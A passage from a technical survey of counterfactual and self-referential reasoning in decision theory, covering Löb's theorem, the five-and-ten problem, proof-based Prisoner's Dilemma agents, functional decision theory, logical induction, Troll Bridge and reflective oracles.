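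Each agent has its own measure of similarity between possible runs of the system. If the applicant's measure excludes runs in which her gender is different, she could not have changed anything to avoid a rejection that depended on gender. The same hiring system can therefore satisfy the requirement from the recruiter's point of view but not from the applicant's.

Reasoning about time also creates a difficulty for selection functions, because there may be no closest run to select. If a warning light actually stays on forever, we can ask what would have happened had it turned off for good at some point. For every run in which it does, there is another in which it turns off later and which is therefore closer to the actual run. Finkbeiner and Siber follow Lewis, whose definition doesn't require a closest state. On his definition, a > p is true if there is some a-run such that p is true in every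 a-run at least as close as it is.

### What checking costs

Evaluating a formula in a small finite model is easy, since a program can work through the formula's parts state by state. Storing the model may be harder. With ten states, a plausibility ranking has ten entries, while a full selection function has 10,230, one for each of the 1,023 non-empty propositions in each state. In practice, a modeller can usually restrict the selection function to propositions about the agent's acts.

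Finkbeiner and Siber prove that it is decidable whether a finite system satisfies a formula of their logic, even though the system's runs are infinite. However, their method has a non-elementary bound on its running time, a tower of exponentials that gets taller with each nested knowledge or counterfactual operator. They note that logics of knowledge and time already have this problem, and that realistic requirements nest only a few operators. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also report that their stit logic is decidable.

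In epistemic planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal such as "A knows where the key is, and B doesn't know that A knows". A program can check any given plan, but Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that whether a plan exists is undecidable when there are several agents and event models are unrestricted. Each action may multiply the number of states, and beliefs about beliefs can keep the new states from duplicating old ones. The growing model can then simulate the memory of an arbitrary computer, so deciding whether a plan exists would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. Planning becomes decidable under suitable restrictions, such as using only simple event models or describing states only by lists of basic belief statements.

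### Revising the beliefs of several agents

Planners usually store all agents' beliefs in one model without plausibility rankings. This is efficient, but it fails when an agent turns out to be wrong. If a robot is certain that a book is on the table and then sees it on the floor, the observation removes every state the robot considered possible, so it then believes everything. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts the AGM postulates to such models and tests several repairs.

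The simplest operator adds new information if the agent considers it possible, and otherwise starts again from a model in which no agent has any substantive beliefs about the facts. It satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates, but it can change the beliefs of agents who have learned nothing. Suppose robots A and B both believe that a corridor is clear, and each knows what the other believes. A then learns that the corridor is blocked. B has learned nothing, but it stops believing that the corridor is clear and starts believing that A has no opinion about it. The postulates allow this because they do not require B to keep its beliefs when the new information contradicts A's.

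Another of Thielscher and Son's operators keeps B's beliefs about the facts unchanged and changes each state A considers possible so that the new information is true in it. They state that this operator satisfies all their postulates, including those for repeated revision, but the book and magazine example appears to be a counterexample. When the robot learns that the book is on the floor, the operator changes the state where only the magazine is on the floor into one where both are, unless a rule in the model links their positions. The robot then fails to conclude that the magazine is on the table, which violates the multi-agent version of Preservation. The operator changes each state separately, like the update operators that Aravanis and Koutras study.

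### Choosing a logic

Conditional belief is the natural choice for games in which players see one another's moves, because a ranking already specifies how each player would respond to surprises. A belief operator with a separate conditional is better for a single simultaneous choice, particularly when causal independence is in dispute, because the modeller can state it as a formula and test it.

Dynamic epistemic logic suits robots and programs that change things and observe one another, as long as the designer restricts the event models enough for planning to terminate. If the robots or programs can have false information, the designer should add plausibility rankings. Stit logic is more useful for assigning responsibility after the fact than for predicting what would have happened. When engineers know how a system works, causal equations are usually easier to justify than a similarity ordering.

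Some problems need two of these at once. Player 1's reasoning in the three-move game, for example, combines both kinds of supposition. An event model with plausibility rankings can represent her reasoning. Her move is an event that Player 2 observes, and his ranking determines what he believes after observing it.

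## Agents that can prove facts about their own program

A deterministic program that can read its own source code can, given enough time, work out what it will output. If it will output A, then "I output B" contradicts its code. Player 1 at α was also certain of her action, but a modeller could add a state in which she defected and let a selection function pick it. A modeller can't add a state in which this program outputs B without changing the program.

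Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible a counterpossible. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the program can prove both "if I output B, I get a million dollars" and "if I output B, I get nothing". Conditionalising on outputting B doesn't help, because that output has probability 0. Yet some counterpossibles seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can describe how the internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and the description would still seem right after a proof that P does not equal NP.

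### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses this choice to show how correct reasoning can lead a program to make a bad choice. The example has two programs, an agent A and a universe U, which can refer to each other's code.

- U outputs whatever A outputs, so taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10.
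- A spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, U outputs y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

One would expect A to find no such proof and take the $10. But let S be the sentence "if A outputs 5, U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, U outputs 0", and suppose A's search can find a proof of S.

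1. A finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it outputs 5.
2. U then outputs 5, which makes the first half of S true.
3. A does not output 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because a material conditional with a false "if" part is always true.

So if S is provable, S is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 then implies that S is provable.

### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. By coding programs and proofs as numbers, one can use it to prove facts about them. In this section, □P means that PA proves P. Löb's theorem is that

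if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The same holds for stronger systems that include PA. Anyone who trusts PA will accept □P → P for every sentence P, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P. If P is "0 = 1", □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

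The usual proof of Löb's theorem starts by constructing a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to □Ψ → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P".

1. If PA proves Ψ, it can also check that proof and so prove □Ψ. From Ψ and □Ψ it can prove P. Hence □Ψ → □P.
2. By assumption □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
3. This is what Ψ says, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. PA can therefore prove □Ψ, and with step 2 it proves P.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, so A finds the proof and takes the $5.

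Given how U works, S is true exactly when A outputs 5, so A takes the $5 because it can prove that it takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, and uses "spurious counterfactual" for the same problem in reasoning that relies less on proofs. The logic is sound, and S is true. PA also proves from the definition of U that if A outputs 10, U outputs 10, but this proof doesn't affect what A does.

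### The length and order of the search

A real program has to stop searching eventually. Löb's original theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof of S is short enough to find, but Andrew Critch proved a version that does, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let P(k) be a sentence about a program that searches for proofs of up to k symbols. Suppose the system proves, for all k above some number, that if P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then P(k) is true. Then for every large enough k, P(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols. So A takes the $10 if its search is too short to find the spurious proof, but chooses worse if its search is long enough to find it.

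The order of A's search doesn't matter, because A outputs 5 if it ever finds a suitable proof and 10 otherwise. Order does matter for a more even-handed agent that looks for any proof of what both actions lead to, and takes the better action according to the first such proof it finds. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But if we replace U with a much more complicated program that does the same thing, the straightforward proof has to work through the complications, while the spurious one bypasses them and may be shorter.

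### Acting against the proof

Soares and Fallenstein discuss an algorithm that goes through outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each action to see whether PA proves "if I output this action, I get this outcome", and it performs the first action for which PA proves this. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with $10, and PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10.

The algorithm also cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It first searches for a proof that some action yields 3 and finds none. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, because the copy's output is always the same as its own.

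Soares and Fallenstein, drawing on work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, explain why spurious proofs do no harm here. Suppose PA could prove that the agent won't take some action. Then PA could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since everything follows from a contradiction. The agent would therefore take either this action or another one that provably leads to the best outcome. It can't take this action, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or there is no action that PA can prove the agent won't take.

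A designer can write the same protection into the program as an explicit rule. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a given action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If PA proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, S implies that the agent won't take the $10, so a proof of S would lead it to take the $10 and make S false. Therefore, if the first search goes slightly further than the main one, PA has no proof of S within the main search's reach.

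Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm needs a device that can tell whether a proof of any length exists, which no computer can do in general. They defend the algorithm as a definition of choosing well rather than a practical method. The algorithm also needs a proof of what will happen, so it gives no guidance when outcomes depend on chance. PA may be too weak to supply that proof if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

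### Reasoning about a separate program

The five-and-ten problem arises from self-reference, but Soares and Fallenstein show that having one program reason about another can make matters worse. Suppose their algorithm has to find the best action for a program that always outputs Low, where High would yield 3, Med 2 and Low 1. If it considers Med before High, it recommends Med, because PA proves that the program won't output Med and therefore that if it does, the payoff is 3. If the algorithm were evaluating itself, acting on such a proof would contradict it. Here the recommendation doesn't change what the program outputs, so nothing contradicts the proof, although Med would yield only 2.

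Alternatively, the agent can reason as if it were replaced by a program that always outputs 5, then by one that always outputs 10, and work out what U would do in each case. This is an intervention on its own output, and it solves the five-and-ten problem because each substitute is trivial to analyse. But another program that reads the agent's code may respond differently to a substitute than to the agent itself.

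### Preferring shorter proofs

Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured, roughly, that if PA proves both "if P, then Q" and "if P, then not Q", the statement with the much shorter proof describes what would really happen if P were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an agent A and a program U. A outputs 1 if PA proves "if A outputs 1, U outputs 10", and outputs 2 otherwise. If A outputs 2, U outputs 5. If A outputs 1, U outputs 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise.

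Mathematicians almost universally believe that PA is consistent, so it seems that A would get 10 by outputting 1. But PA proves that it would get 0:

1. Suppose A outputs 1. Then its search succeeded, so PA proves that if A outputs 1, U outputs 10.
2. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that A outputs 1, and hence that U outputs 10.
3. U outputs 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
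4. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U outputs 0.

PA cannot prove that outputting 1 would lead to anything other than 0, so Garrabrant's conjecture gives the wrong answer. The conjecture also gives the wrong answer if A looks only at proofs of up to n symbols. PA can then prove that outputting 1 yields 10, but only with a proof longer than n, while the length of the proof that outputting 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n.

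The first step is to infer from the action A takes that A's search succeeded. DeRose excludes this kind of backtracking from deliberation. The Troll Bridge problem, which also arises for agents uncertain of their own output, depends on a similar step.

### Modal agents

A designer can work out in advance which self-fulfilling proofs exist instead of trying to prevent them. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines modal agents, whose actions depend only on which statements about their opponent's behaviour are provable. A formula of provability logic can describe such an agent, with every reference to an action inside a □. By a theorem about this logic, such a description has exactly one solution, and a simple procedure finds it.

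The procedure assigns each statement a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P is true at a level if P is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement counts as provable there, as it would if PA were inconsistent. PA proves a statement if it is true at every level. Each statement's value eventually stops changing as the level increases, and that final value is its actual truth value.

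The five-and-ten agent fits the same pattern. If p is "A outputs 5", the agent's program amounts to p ↔ □p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is true. At level 1, □p is true because p is true at every lower level, so p is true again. The same reasoning applies at every higher level. The agent therefore takes the $5, and a designer could find this out without looking for the spurious proof.

### Programs that read each other's code

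The economic question behind modal agents comes from Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. One such equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets a payoff of at most 1 instead of 2. But CliqueBot is brittle because it defects even against a trivially different version of itself.

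Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. PA proves that if it proves that both cooperate, then both do, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both cooperate. The same argument leaves the five-and-ten agent $5 worse off, but here it gives each player a payoff of 2. It works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

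FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although FairBot could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates. The first is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second is a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs a stronger system for the second proof, PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

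| Match (action of the first program) | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove this, because FairBot would cooperate at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. PA+1 excludes that level, so it can prove that FairBot defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot, and also with itself.

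Reasoning about unconditional substitutes can also lower an agent's payoff against PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects. An agent that evaluates its actions by imagining itself replaced with these programs therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It defects and gets 1, whereas a second PrudentBot in its place would get 2.

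No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards behavior that PrudentBot avoids. They also caution that their results don't show that rational agents would cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas, because a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial and the proofs might take a lot of computation.

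### Cooperation with limited searches

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that search only for proofs of up to k characters. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier. Critch and colleagues presented the problem to roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% guessed that the search would find no proof and the program would fall back on its default.

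Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They report that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but they missed a spurious conditional. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that with a long enough search DIMCID defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the "if" part would be false. DIMCID would find that conditional and defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect. This is the five-and-ten problem again, and the argument doesn't depend on what CooperateBot actually does.

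Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof. They also determined what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same k, which Critch and colleagues had left open. In their proof system, swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so one program must cooperate and the other defect. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

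Nine of the 78 pairings among their twelve main programs remain unresolved. Their outcomes depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search for proofs of up to k symbols fails. If such proofs are short enough, two copies of a version of PrudentBot that limits both of its searches to k symbols also cooperate; otherwise they defect. Barasz and colleagues had avoided this problem by using PA+1 for the second search, but a stronger proof system doesn't remove the limit on proof length.

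Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. With eight programs, all 1,000 random starting populations end in full cooperation if the unresolved proofs are too long to find, and 95.9% do if the proofs are short enough to find. These figures depend on which programs the population starts with, and they assume that programs can read each other's code in full. If players can change what their programs do in ways their opponents can't detect, every pure equilibrium leads to mutual defection, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

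Language models can read an opponent's program without the long proof searches. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests them in games of this kind, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program, in place of formal proofs. This loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation, because a model can misread a program that will defect.

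### Whether implication can stand in for a counterfactual

A critic could say that the five-and-ten problem was predictable, because the material conditional was never a plausible account of what would happen if an agent did something it won't do. On this view, the problem shows only that the designer used the wrong conditional, and reveals nothing about self-knowledge.

Defenders of proof-based agents can reply that these agents act on what they can prove, and provability is a stricter test than truth. Bonanno's argument that material conditionals suffice for deliberation requires the agent to consider each of its actions possible. The rule of acting against proofs has a similar effect, because an agent that cannot rule out an action cannot prove a conditional about it merely by disproving the "if" part. Critics also have no ready replacement for the material conditional, since a selection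 function would need a state in which the program outputs B.

This reply works for the five-and-ten problem but not for the counterexample about proof length. With an unlimited search, PA cannot prove that A won't output 1, so its proof of "if A outputs 1, U outputs 0" cannot simply refute the "if" part. The proof relies instead on what A's outputting 1 would indicate about PA. Provable implication therefore behaves like indicative supposition. That is useful against an exact copy, where the agent's output settles what the copy outputs, but misleading when the output is only a sign that PA is inconsistent.

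Soares and Fallenstein themselves doubt that implication is the right way to formalise counterpossibles. A replacement would have to specify which other mathematical facts would change if a program's output were different, and they are unsure whether this question has a meaningful answer.

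## Agents uncertain about what their own program will do

A program that hasn't yet worked out its own output can assign a probability to each possible output. It can then condition on any action with positive probability, but this can still lead to bad choices. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When the agent conditions on going right, it infers that it is malfunctioning and expects things to go badly. It therefore keeps going left, even if the right-hand path is better. A modeller still has to decide where the agent's probabilities come from and what else changes when the agent imagines a different output.

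### Intervening on the decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep the interventions of causal decision theory but apply them at a different point. A causal decision theorist sets the agent's physical act. A functional decision theorist sets the output of the procedure that selects the act:

value of *a* = expected utility after setting "the output of this procedure, given these beliefs and observations" to *a*.

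Everything that depends on the procedure's output changes with it, including the acts of copies and the predictions of anyone who has modelled the procedure accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other.

Soares and Fallenstein draw two graphs for a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, shown here with new labels.

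```
   Causal graph                 Logical graph

 Act 1      Act 2             Procedure's output
    \        /                   /        \
     v      v                   v          v
     Payoff 1                 Act 1      Act 2
                                 \        /
                                  v      v
                                  Payoff 1
```

In the causal graph, setting Act 1 leaves Act 2 alone, so Player 1 defects for the usual reason. In the logical graph, she sets the procedure's output:

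- If the output is C, both players cooperate and she gets 2.
- If the output is D, both players defect and she gets 1.

She therefore cooperates. Cooperating can also be better when the copy is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting.

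In Newcomb's problem, a functional decision theorist takes one box, as an evidential decision theorist does, because she imagines the prediction changing with her choice. But she smokes in the lesion case. The lesion doesn't model her decision, so her risk of cancer stays the same when she imagines deciding differently.

Functional decision theory has stranger consequences when the agent has already seen what the predictor did. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer who predicts that the agent will pay starts a program that will publish damaging information unless the agent pays $1,000. She doesn't start it otherwise. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists pay, since the program is already running. A functional decision theorist refuses, because a procedure that refuses would rarely attract blackmail. If the blackmailer mistakenly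 targets a refuser with probability e, refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, which is less than the cost of paying when e is below 0.1%. An agent that receives the threat by mistake still refuses and loses the million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they judge a procedure by its average result.

### Which computations count as the same procedure

All these results assume a graph that shows what depends on the procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to derive such a graph from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It is also unclear what an agent should think about a program that relies on a rough model of that agent.

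Two simple tests for whether another program is a version of the agent don't work. If only identical code counts, the agent, like CliqueBot, fails to recognise a trivially different version of itself. If any program with provably the same output counts, the test is too lenient. An agent that in fact cooperates has provably the same output as CooperateBot, so it would conclude that if it defected, CooperateBot would defect too.

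Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal decision theory needs a graph too, but they admit that Pearl has explained how to discover causes, while nobody has done the same for these other dependencies. Their better reply is that people already reason about such dependencies. A mathematician can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people often notice when someone is predicting them. An agent also only needs to answer questions like "how would this predictor's prediction differ if my procedure had a different output?", which doesn't require a general theory of counterpossibles.

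This is a reasonable defence of using the theory in clear cases, such as exact copies. But the theory provides no way to settle disagreements about whether a rough model of an agent is close enough.

A critic might object that no agent can change the output of a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a deterministic agent can't change its physical act either, so causal decision theorists also ask the agent to imagine something impossible.

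### Probabilities for unproved statements

Functional decision theory also requires probabilities for mathematical facts, such as what a predictor's program will output. Ordinary probability theory assigns every theorem probability 1, however hard it is to prove, so it assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to sentences not yet proved or refuted.

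Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.7 expresses a probability of 0.7. Each day the reasoner sets new prices while a separate process proves theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit its prices. Exploiting them roughly means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, defines "efficiently computable" as computable in polynomial time.

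Suppose that no efficient program can predict remote binary digits of π better than chance, and that the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is 1" at 0.7. A trader that sells one share for each digit receives 0.7 per share and pays out 0.5 on average, so its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep making this mistake.

*Logical Induction* proves that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem-proving process. However, the guarantee concerns the long run, and the algorithm uses more computing power each day. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

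An agent could use a logical inductor to calculate its expected payoff conditional on each action, and take the action with the highest payoff. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows how this can go wrong even in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. The bet makes the $10 look worthless, so the agent takes the $5. The bet is then void, so the trader keeps its money and can make the same bet next time.

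A comment on Garrabrant's post describes a way to repair this example by giving probability 1 to whatever the agent has already proved. The repair doesn't help an agent that lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to.

Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. This is dangerous because some actions are disastrous even if tried only once. Garrabrant also shows that the results can mislead the agent. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for taking the $10, and a much larger reward if a predictor with the same beliefs as the agent expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't foresee the random choices, so they don't affect its prediction. The agent therefore learns that taking the $10 always gives a higher reward, and misses the much larger one. For the same reason, an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful imitator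 learns to defect.

### The Troll Bridge

An agent can also reject a safe action because of a valid argument. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* gives an example, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, −10 if a troll blows up the bridge as it crosses, and 0 for staying off the bridge. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the purely logical version, the troll does so only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent.

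In the probabilistic version, the agent is certain of everything it can prove, and it follows these rules:

- If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
- If it gives not crossing probability 0, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and doesn't cross if they are tied.

The first two rules are meant to prevent spurious proofs, like the rule of acting against a proof. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. So the agent could cross safely if it did so because crossing looked better. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

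1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from not crossing.
3. It therefore didn't cross because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because of the first rule.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if B is provable, B is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing would lead to −10, so it doesn't cross. It would refuse however small the loss. Even with a loss of only 0.000001, the agent wouldn't cross, although crossing would be worth the risk unless the chance of an explosion exceeded about 99.99999%.

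Demski reports, without giving the proof, that logical inductors that explore at random also fail in a version of the problem where the troll punishes random crossings too. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices the argument and stops crossing.

One reader defended the agent, arguing that it shouldn't cross if crossing would show its logic to be broken. Demski replies with an analogy to chess. A player considering an odd move should work out the position it leads to, rather than assume that only a mad player would make the move and that she would therefore play the rest of the game badly.

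In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests avoiding this problem by giving the agent counterfactual expectations that it does not calculate from its conditional ones. He argues that the two should agree in real situations, because otherwise a bookmaker could exploit the agent, but that they can differ within a hypothetical argument. Step 3 then fails, because even if the agent had proved B, it might still counterfactually expect 10 from crossing, and so cross for an ordinary reason without provoking the troll. Without step 3, the proof of B fails, so the agent can also expect 10 conditional on crossing. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that makes the two kinds of expectation agree when they should.

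### Randomising at a fixed point

Logical inductors improve their beliefs over time, whereas reflective oracles give agents consistent beliefs about one another from the start, including about agents that are predicting them. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. An ordinary oracle can't reliably predict programs that consult it, because a program could obtain the oracle's prediction of its output and then output something else.

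A reflective oracle gets around this by answering some questions at random. It takes questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than q?", where the program may consult the oracle itself. For programs that always halt, it must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, where the oracle is allowed to randomise. These probabilities are a fixed point because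 the oracle's answers lead to behaviour consistent with them.

As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts, Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. The following year, Leike and colleagues showed that some are limit-computable. This means a program can produce approximations that get as close as one likes to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current one is.

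Game theorists can use reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. A Bayesian player can learn to predict the other players if her prior gives their actual strategies positive probability. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who hold beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a reflective oracle to define agents that can give positive probability to other agents as powerful as themselves.

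Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that earlier work did not fully solve the original problem for Bayesian players in known, repeated games. Their own set of strategies contains every computable strategy and a best strategy for every reasonable prior over the set. In known repeated games, Bayesian players using this set converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. Players who don't know the game can still converge by repeatedly drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting on it for a while. All these strategies are limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which matters for universal learning agents.

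The players must all share one oracle, because the oracle selects the fixed point for their beliefs about one another. In the game with two cafés, for example, one oracle might lead both people to the first café and another might lead both to the second, so people who consulted different oracles could miss each other.

Reflective oracles also don't determine which kind of supposition an agent should use. An agent that chooses its best reply to a correct probability for Player 2's action still defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even if Player 2 is a copy of the agent.

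### Judging an agent by estimates it has tested

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), an agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward from that option and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The model doesn't define rewards for the options the agent passes over, which avoids the question of what they would have yielded.

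A choice between two options illustrates the need for agents that are uncertain about what their own program will do. The first option pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that chose the first option would know that the second was worth 1, and so should have chosen the second. But if it chose the second, it would know that the second was worth 0. So no deterministic agent can know the value of both options and choose the better one.

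Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion uses hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it by following its recommendations, and the total reward in those tests falls further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

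One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 1/2. The safe option always gives that reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times and must eventually estimate its own reward to be at least 1/2. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also be at least 1/2 in the long run. The other option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent chooses the safe option in all but a vanishing share of decisions. A hypothesis that recommends the other option and promises 1 yields 0 in every test.

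Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its budget. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. A small allowance lets them try again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so mistaken promises have less and less effect on the average. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

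An agent of this kind learns to value unpredictable digits of π at 1/2. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that choice reliably pays more. By the same reasoning, it would learn to cross the troll's bridge in the purely logical version, with the payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If PA is consistent, the agent always receives the full reward when it follows a hypothesis that recommends crossing and promises that reward.

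Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each aims only at its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself, some pair of these agents comes arbitrarily close to that mixture in the long run. This includes mutual cooperation, which gives each player more than the 1 it can guarantee itself by defecting. The theorem doesn't show that every pair will cooperate.

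The theory assumes that the agent faces many decisions and can survive its mistakes and learn from them. It guarantees nothing about any particular decision. Because the agent must keep testing tempting hypotheses, it is a poor model for choices where one mistake would be fatal.

The tests can also mislead the agent if others respond to them differently than to its usual choices. The result about Newcomb's problem holds only if one-boxing pays whenever the agent does it, including during tests. Suppose the agent usually takes both boxes, and the predictor can foresee its usual choices but not its tests. When the agent tests one-boxing, the box it takes is empty, just as Garrabrant's agent gains nothing by exploring.

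## Agents that learn from their own behaviour

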